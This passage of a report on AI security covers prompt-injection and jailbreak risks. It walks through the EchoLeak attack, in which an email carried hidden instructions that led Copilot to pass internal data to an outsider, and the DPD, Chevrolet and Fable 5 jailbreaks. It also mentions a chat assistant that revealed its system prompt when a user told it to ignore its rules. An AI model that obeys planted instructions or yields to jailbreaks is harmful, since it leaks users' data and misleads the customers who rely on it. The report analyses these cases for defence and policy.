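This is probably part of the answer, since failed attacks rarely make the news. But defenses should also reduce the number of leaks, and sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in both the vote and the incident data after companies have spent decades trying to protect confidential data. Defenses could explain the difference only if they worked much better against prompt injection than against leaks.

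There is little sign that they do. Wilson says that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that teaches hacking skills, reports that OWASP itself acknowledges there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. Deployers also do not seem to have made successful injections harmless by limiting what a fooled model can do. If they had, one would expect few incidents of excessive agency, but OWASP found that both the vote and the data supported moving that risk up.

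Another explanation is that incident records may undercount prompt injection, if many reports describe the damage but not the cause. Suppose an attacker's hidden instruction makes an agent delete a database. Someone sorting the incident could label it prompt injection, after the cause, or excessive agency, after the reason it did so much damage. The second label would be natural because OWASP defines excessive agency to include damaging actions whatever made the model misbehave.

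Many attacks also never reach a public database. A user who has jailbroken a chatbot for criminal purposes has no reason to report it, and the deployer may not notice. A company that runs a service on its own computers can fix it without telling anyone. The incident data is therefore especially weak evidence about jailbreaks that lead to harm outside the application.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* takes the incident data more at face value. The company, which sells security software, argues that practitioners focus on attackers, while the most expensive failures involve no attacker and occur when something downstream relies on a model's wrong output. The ranking data supports the claim about focus better than the claim about expense. It shows that misinformation appears often, but it counts incidents without measuring their cost, and one successful theft could do more damage than a hundred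 false answers.

A better test would compare organizations with strong and weak defences that face similar attacks, or count attempts as well as successes. If OWASP is right, poorly defended organizations should suffer many more successful injections. Without such a comparison, OWASP's decision to rank prompt injection first depends mostly on professional judgment, which could still be sound because a risk can be serious before it produces many public incidents.

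### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is one of the clearest examples of the attacks these lists are meant to prevent. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft and published their findings in June 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

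An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot could follow the instructions and pass internal information to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

The flaw put at risk whatever Copilot could reach on that employee's behalf, potentially including private messages and confidential company files. Most of this information belonged to Microsoft's customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected.

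An attack would have caused a loss of confidentiality, which security teams already knew how to recognize and describe. Microsoft's entry in the vulnerability catalogue accordingly describes an unauthorized attacker who can disclose information over a network. The attack did not require anyone to ask for dangerous knowledge, and it would not have made anyone better at building a weapon.

The customers in this case owned the data but could not fully protect it themselves, because only Microsoft, which had built the application, could repair it. A customer could have reduced the possible damage by giving Copilot access to fewer files, but that would have made it less useful. Large organizations often buy AI applications this way, so the company that suffers a loss may have to rely on a supplier to prevent it.

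EchoLeak would be difficult to sort in OWASP's data too, because it fits three entries. The attack began with a prompt injection, would have ended in the disclosure of sensitive information, and depended on how the application handled the model's output. A database that allowed only one label per attack would leave out two of these problems.

### What a jailbreak costs when no data leaks

Many security specialists consider an ordinary chatbot jailbreak a minor problem. An engineer argues in a post on tianpan.co (2026) that if a user jailbreaks a chatbot into saying something inappropriate, the damage is limited to that conversation. HackerDNA advises testers to leave chat jailbreaks until last because they make "the best screenshots and the least valuable findings".

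This is often a reasonable order of priorities for a deployer, but the claim about the conversation is true only of the application. A user can publish a screenshot of an offensive answer, or follow dangerous instructions long after closing the chat.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD in Britain, could not get useful help from its chatbot with a missing parcel. He persuaded it to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was, then posted screenshots that spread widely online. DPD lost no data, but it had to switch off the AI part of the chatbot and explain itself to the press, blaming an error after a system update.

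A month earlier, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had discovered that its chatbot would do more than talk about cars. Chris Bakke got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The dealership did not sell him the car, and the chatbot soon went offline.

A court would probably not have enforced this bargain. Bakke had dictated the terms himself, and a seller could argue that no reasonable person would take such an offer seriously. Liability is a more realistic concern when a customer believes a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline was not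 responsible for what its chatbot said.

The Air Canada case shows that a deployer can be liable for its chatbot's statements. Nobody had jailbroken that chatbot, so the case does not show that a company must honour promises a user obtained through a jailbreak. The risk from a jailbreak may therefore be greater when someone other than the attacker relies on the result, for example if an attacker gets false information into an answer that another customer reads.

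Other visitors used the Chevrolet chatbot to write computer code. This is a small example of a third cost, the computing power needed for every answer. A user who gets a shop's assistant to ignore its topic limits can use it as a general-purpose AI service at the shop's expense. A single visitor costs very little, but thousands of visitors or automated requests could be expensive.

Agents make this problem worse. In ReversingLabs' article, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security explains that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including searches, calls to other services and retries of failed steps. An attacker can use this to exhaust a deployer's budget, which is known as "denial of wallet". A faulty agent stuck in a loop can do the same without an attacker. OWASP includes both under unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth place to sixth because these costs have become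 more visible.

The harm a jailbreak does to the deployer is a poor guide to how dangerous the answer is. DPD's chatbot wrote a poem that endangered nobody, but the company suffered because the customer published it. Someone planning a serious crime would keep the answers private, and might cost the deployer only a few cents in computing power.

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is a legal counterpart to these lists. It requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime.

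Article 15 requires a system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its makers must take measures against poisoned data or models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The duty falls mainly on the company that puts the system on the market, which may have built it on another developer's model.

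The wording fits an outsider who hides an instruction in a document better than it fits a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot. A customer with a valid account is arguably not an unauthorized third party, though the provision on inputs designed to cause mistakes might still apply. In any case, an ordinary customer service chatbot like DPD's is unlikely to count as high-risk.

Article 15 uses the vocabulary of system security, but it also protects people outside the company. The Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk because of its effects on people's lives, so the duty also helps honest applicants when a rival tries to manipulate the software. OWASP has some influence on how companies will meet this requirement because, according to its *AI Exchange*, a guide to AI security, the guide shaped the draft security standard for the Act.

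In December 2025, the US agency NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which is voluntary guidance. The profile applies to AI the general Cybersecurity Framework that many organizations already use to manage security risks. Its three parts cover securing an organization's own AI systems, using AI to defend the organization, and resisting attacks that use AI.

A prompt injection against a company's assistant belongs in the first part. The third part covers some of the consequences of jailbreaks elsewhere. For example, if a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to write convincing fraudulent emails, the companies that receive them can use the profile to prepare. The profile treats these companies as potential victims who need better defences, and largely leaves making the chatbot harder to jailbreak to the people who build and run it.

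## Does a jailbreak count as a security vulnerability?

Most AI companies that address jailbreaks in their rules for outside researchers exclude them. Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws in their products. Each programme's scope, the list of problems it accepts, shows what the company treats as a vulnerability in practice.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and only three accepted it. Ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while all nine that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted it. These numbers are small, but the rules at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI follow the same pattern.

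### The test of harm to someone else

Microsoft calls its scale for rating flaws a "bug bar", and in 2023 it published a version for AI systems. The current version rates prompt-based attacks by their result.

| What the attacker can do | How Microsoft treats it |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything | Critical |
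| Do the same, but only if the victim clicks or otherwise takes part | Important |
| Only influence what the model writes | A content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |
| Extract the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that could expose a company's files through an unopened email, fits the description in the top row. Whether an attack requires a click matters because a cautious victim might not click, but caution can't stop an attack that needs no action from the victim.

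The ratings also affect payment. Under the late 2024 terms of its Copilot bounty, Microsoft paid $12,000 to $30,000 for a Critical flaw and $4,000 to $12,000 for an Important one, depending on the quality of the report. It paid nothing for flaws with lower ratings. The terms also excluded prompt injections that affect only the attacker or produce content that only the attacker sees.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced the 2023 version, explains the reasoning. A flaw is out of scope if only the attacker sees the manipulated response. It is more severe if the response goes directly to other users or is used in decisions that affect them.

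Google made a similar distinction in its 2023 criteria. It accepted injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or other assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect other users. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google excluded using a product to generate forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session", and gave jailbreaks as the example.

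In October 2025, Google replaced these criteria with a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app. heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* gives the example of an attacker using a doctored calendar entry to open someone's smart shutters. Stealing sensitive data can earn up to $15,000. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists three categories that earn up to $5,000: helping phishing attacks, stealing a model, and manipulating the context that a victim's AI works with. Google also pays for attacks that unlock features without authorization or persistently disable a service. Bonuses for quality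 and novelty can raise a single reward to $30,000.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty, separate from its existing bounty for security flaws. The new programme covers real abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026), but OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from it too. It does accept attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

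All three companies therefore apply roughly the same test, which is whether the attack harms someone other than the attacker through the product. The victim can be the company itself. For example, Microsoft rates theft of a confidential model as Critical, and OpenAI accepts reports of flaws that expose its proprietary information.

The words "through the product" exclude most of the harm that frontier safety policies cover. If a user builds a weapon from a chatbot's instructions, the harm to its victims happens outside the product.

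### Where companies send reports of jailbreaks

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme because such a programme is not "the right format" for problems with content. It asks people to report them through each product's feedback function instead. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this function records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to work out why the model misbehaved and to improve its training over the long term.

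This is a good reason to send the reports to a different team but a weak reason not to pay for them, since Google could reward the best reports submitted through the feedback function.

OpenAI runs private bounty campaigns for certain types of harm, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply to join them. A jailbreak that earns nothing in the public programme might therefore qualify for a reward if a suitable campaign is open and the researcher who found the jailbreak has been accepted into it.

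Microsoft has changed its rules the most. In 2023, it treated extracting a system prompt as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. It no longer counts this as a vulnerability. It has also added a table of content-related issues. One entry covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if the model provides information "not readily available publicly", and another covers content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs for harmful activities.

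These two entries come close to the idea of uplift in frontier safety policies. But Microsoft lists them in the same table as profanity, and for everything in that table it decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, without rating its severity.

Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have moved jailbreaks into its ordinary system since then. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was not changing its general bug bar, even though people were finding flaws faster. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, from March 2026, presents the new AI programme as a success and mentions no change to its scope.

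### Three cases under three sets of rules

In the first case, an email assistant sends a victim's private messages to a stranger. In the second, a user gets a chatbot to insult them. In the third, a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, including details that are hard to find elsewhere.

| Case | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaks a victim's email | Critical, or Important if the victim has to click | In scope as theft of sensitive data, for up to $15,000 before bonuses | In scope if the attack works at least half the time |
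| Chatbot insults its own user | No severity rating; at most a content-related issue | Out of scope; report through product feedback | Out of scope; rude language is one of OpenAI's examples |
| Chatbot gives its own user weapons instructions | No severity rating; may be in scope for investigation as a content-related issue | Out of scope; report through product feedback | Out of scope in the public programme; a private campaign on biological risk may cover it |

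The weapons instructions may be the most serious of these for the public, but like the insult, they fail the ordinary test because only the attacker sees the result. Microsoft and OpenAI do distinguish the two cases, but outside their usual ratings and public rewards.

Google's 2023 criteria also came close to making this distinction. They excluded anything harmful that people could already do with other tools, such as getting an answer that is available online. That rule alone would not exclude a jailbreak that revealed something new and dangerous, but the exclusion of content in the attacker's own session seems to.

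In an article explaining jailbreaks to security teams, Microsoft (2024) used a different standard, under which a jailbreak's severity depends on the guardrail it gets around. By that standard, the weapons instructions would rank far above the insult, but the bug bar has no row that expresses the difference.

A company can address a danger that its bounty programme doesn't cover. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, deal with biological weapons in their frontier safety policies, and a company can investigate a report without paying for it. But Microsoft's security team uses severity ratings to sort incoming reports, so a report without a rating must get urgent attention some other way.

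The gap extends to less extreme content. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported incidents involving the vendors they studied, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident figures come largely from news coverage, which is skewed towards visible failures. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through separate safety channels, but they do not conclude that bounty programmes should accept the reports.

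### Can a jailbreak get a CVE number?

The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities in which EchoLeak appears. It authorizes organizations, often the products' makers, to assign catalogue numbers. Customers, security companies and researchers can use a number to be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two ways. The first is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions fits this definition poorly, as the toxic gas example did. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak could fit this definition if a developer's ban on helping with weapons counts as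 a security policy.

Other rules support both sides. An organization may not refuse to assign a number solely because the product uses AI, and it should assign one whether or not a fix exists. But behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" generally should not count either, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

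The rule on imperfect detection makes it hard for jailbreaks to count as vulnerabilities, because classifiers are detectors that everyone expects to miss some attacks. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, Keller reports that the CVE Program's AI working group suggested something similar early on: prompt injections that only bypass detection should generally not get a CVE number, while those that expose personal data could. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) show that by October of that year the group had drafted a playbook on the subject, which emphasized that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

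OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy expressly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). The maker of a product usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If it refuses to assign a number and the flaw is already public, a higher body within the CVE Program must then decide.

Actual entries are less consistent than one might expect from these policies. A database run by CIRCL, a computer security response centre in Luxembourg, lists 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, MITRE's category for products that fail to separate outside data from the builder's instructions. One is a flaw in the software platform GitLab, where a prompt injection could leak the contents of a private issue (a record of a bug or task). It clearly passes the test of harm to someone else.

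Another entry, from November 2026, concerns OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant revealed its hidden system prompt to logged-in users who told it to ignore its rules. Microsoft would not call this a vulnerability. The behaviour threatens no other user directly, although the company running the assistant may have wanted to keep the prompt secret. The same behaviour can therefore receive a CVE number in one product and be rejected as a vulnerability in another.

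### Does a vulnerability need a patch?

Another argument for excluding jailbreaks is that a company cannot patch them. An ordinary bug is often a mistake in particular lines of code. The company corrects those lines in an update and closes the report. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that comes from a model's training, so there may be no single mistake to correct.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the CVE catalogue exists to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", while most attacks on models exploit the normal way a model turns inputs into outputs. Giving one model a CVE number would only repeat that models of its kind are open to a known type of attack. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, since users can identify and replace those specific weights.

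Companies give similar reasons for their bounty rules. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that problems with model safety "cannot be fixed directly", and Google as saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". Meta cited results that researchers cannot consistently reproduce.

A jailbroken model is arguably not working normally, because its developer trained it to refuse. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a jailbreak to the exploitation of a software vulnerability because it gets a model to do something its designers meant it to refuse. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from April 2026, also gives some support to a broader view, explaining that the CWE catalogue mostly describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether the cause lies in design, code, configuration or data. MITRE adds that common attacks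 on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them.

Companies also accept reports of some flaws that have no complete fix. Nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection, yet Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all pay for reports of it. OpenAI requires that an attack work half the time, which shows that a programme can also handle flaws that don't appear on every attempt. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that abuse risks, unlike security flaws, are often inherent to a product's features and need protections against exploitation at scale. Google offered up to $13,337 for reports of these risks. One of its examples was a technique for manipulating Google Maps ratings with large numbers of fake reviews.

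A defender of the current rules could reply that a company can often fix a particular injection attack even if it can't fix injection in general. For example, it can block the route the data leaves by, or remove the assistant's ability to send files. With a jailbreak, the dangerous answer is itself the harm, so there is no later step inside the product to block.

Classifiers partly address this, because they can block the model's response before it reaches the user. A developer who receives a report of a new jailbreak can generate many variations of it, train the classifier to recognize them, and deploy the new classifier without retraining the main model. A single report can therefore lead to protection against a whole class of attacks.

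Piao and colleagues cite Anthropic's expansion of its bounty programme as an example of the belief that safeguards will improve with time and attention. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* records rewards of up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. Anthropic evidently thinks it can learn enough from these reports to justify paying for them.

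An updated classifier is still not a patch in the usual sense, because attackers may find a variation it does not recognize, and a stricter classifier may block more harmless questions. Google's defences against fake reviews have the same limits, so the requirement for a victim within the product better explains why a company would pay for one kind of report and not the other.

The case for CVE numbers is weaker than the case for bounties. The more a developer relies on classifiers, the more a jailbreak looks like a way around imperfect detection, which the CVE rules normally exclude. A software error that made a classifier skip some messages would be a stronger candidate for a number. Even then, users of a hosted model would have nothing to install, and OpenAI generally does not assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. A bounty can be useful even if a jailbreak does not qualify for a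 number and users have nothing to install, because the developer only needs to learn about the jailbreak and improve its safeguards.

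## What happened when the US government acted on a jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models three days after their release, following a report that researchers had jailbroken one of them. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the export controls were the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

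### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organizations the model for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. An earlier Mythos model, from April, could already find unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks without human help.

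Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Testers did find more limited ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the UK institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

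Amazon's researchers then found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

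There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports a third version from Sacks, a White House adviser, who said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that Amodei refused.

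Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

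### Eighteen days offline

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 18 June, a congressional letter to Lutnick said that this new use of export controls raised important questions for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which credited "significant progress" in the talks, and reports that he now considered the safeguards appropriate. On 30 June, he withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which cited a new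 evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks that a technology will reach the wrong people. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days offline.

Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country. It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because a user abroad receives answers but not the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

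Export rules are designed to control who receives a technology. They are poorly suited to flaws that the developer might be able to repair, because they include no obvious step for judging how serious a flaw is or how long a repair should take.

### What the evidence showed

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organizations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

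Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It says many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

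Anthropic was a party to the dispute and had a great deal of money at stake. As it prepared to go public that autumn, it warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But anyone with the report could easily check Anthropic's comparison by giving the same tasks to the same models.

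The comparison is good evidence that these particular results gave attackers little uplift, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. If even a small model can complete a task, a stronger model's success at it doesn't show whether the bypass unlocked a little of that model's ability or most of it. A more informative test would check whether the bypass lets Fable 5 break targets that otherwise only Mythos 5 can break. Anthropic's post does not describe such a test.

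Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of their view is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards whose jailbreak the government had treated as an emergency.

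### Three readings of the same flaw

| | The government | Anthropic | Moussouris and her allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the flaw? | A gap in the barrier between the public and a model with exceptional hacking ability | A classifier's failure to stop a borderline request | The model has none; the flaws are in the software it examined |
| What determines how serious it is? | What the model could do if the barrier failed | What the bypass adds to other available tools | Whether defenders or attackers gain more |
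| What is the remedy? | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Improve the classifier and monitor users while the model stays available | Give defenders the model and repair the software |

#### The government

The government had reasons to act quickly. Sacks said the report came from a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government, and Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release publicly without strong safeguards. An official told Axios that no other model on the market reached Mythos's level. On that view, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not address the worry about what else Fable 5 could do. Frontier safety policies similarly treat jailbreaks as more serious once a model has crossed a capability threshold.

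But a small gap doesn't prove that a larger one exists, and the administration has not published evidence that this one led to anything larger. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear what evidence the officials had, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

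The bypass also cannot fully explain the order, because the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users were already getting a version with fewer safeguards by design. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by *The Washington Post* that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over who was getting Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

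Anthropic had also been fighting with the administration for months over military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest official account so far at a House of Representatives hearing in July. He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them to for this kind of letter.

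This account is more consistent with a broad concern about who could use the models than with an emergency over one jailbreak. It still doesn't explain what the analysis found, or how a new classifier for Fable 5 changed the assessment of Mythos 5.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Like the government, it judged the flaw by the help it could give people planning cyberattacks, but it counted only the added help, or uplift.

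Anthropic's best argument was that every current model has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one of them justifies withdrawal would, if applied consistently, stop developers from releasing new models at all. The company still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

This leaves open who should decide that a jailbreak is narrow when the facts are new and the developer is losing money. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the specific findings, but on 12 June officials were relying mostly on the company's word.

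#### Moussouris and the open letter

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and did not consider the behaviour a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day. In her view, the model had worked as it should by helping with those tasks.

She and other security professionals signed an open letter, organized by former Facebook head of security Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported more than 100 signatories, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The letter conceded that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but said they were not uniquely good at it. Removing them would therefore deprive defenders of a useful tool while attackers kept using others.

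Moussouris had read Amazon's report, though she acknowledged that her colleagues had not. Their signatures show how much security professionals value these models, but do not independently confirm what the bypass could do. Moussouris also has relevant experience, having co-authored the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. An administration source dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on her technical argument.

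People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried about "proofs of concept", pieces of code that demonstrate a flaw. Moussouris describes scripts for testing whether a repair works. These could be much the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack and check that it now fails. The two sides may therefore agree on most of what the model produced but disagree about who is likely to use it. A list of flaws that helps a company repair its software can also help a criminal break into the computers of companies that haven't installed the repairs.

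The argument for giving defenders access is strongest when attackers have equally good tools. Moussouris expected foreign and open-weight models to match many of Fable 5's abilities within months. Until then, a public model better than anything else attackers can get could still help them, even if most of its users are defenders.

She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. She was partly right. Anthropic says it can now block the technique almost every time, but admits that its new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defenders whose requests trigger the classifier have to use a weaker model.

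### Why a software bug would have led to a patch

Suppose a company sells a tool that finds flaws in software and reserves its most powerful functions for vetted customers. A researcher discovers a bug that lets any customer use some of those functions. Normally, the researcher would report it privately, the company would fix it, and customers would keep using the tool in the meantime. Microsoft, for example, fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot without withdrawing the product.

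The Fable 5 case also began with a private report, from Amazon to Anthropic, but it then took a different course, partly because different people were in danger. A bug like EchoLeak threatens the product's own users, who usually prefer waiting for a patch to losing a product they rely on. A jailbreak threatens outsiders, so withdrawing the product looks like a way to protect the public. Moussouris objects that many of these outsiders depend on security teams that were using the model to protect them.

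Software makers can also usually say when a bug is fixed, but no developer knows how to build guardrails that nobody can bypass. Press reports summarized by Herrera and Nolan suggested that officials wanted such guardrails. If so, Anthropic could comply only by keeping the model offline. The government eventually accepted less. The new classifier targets one technique, and Anthropic still expects people to find other jailbreaks.

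Security teams also have established severity ratings for software bugs. There was no agreed scale for jailbreaks, so there was no common way to judge whether this one was "narrow" or a "national security threat."

Finally, the government had an unusually easy way to get the model withdrawn. Fable 5 ran on servers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners, and one letter made the company turn it off everywhere. Nobody can recall a program from millions of private computers that quickly, so a patch is the only practical option for installed software, however serious the bug.

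Export controls have threatened ordinary security work before. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and sensitive technologies, added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate them for the United States, says the wording was so broad that it accidentally covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The negotiators eventually won exemptions for defensive work. The order of 12 June had no comparable exemption and cut off security teams along with everyone else.

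### Anthropic's commitments and a standing process

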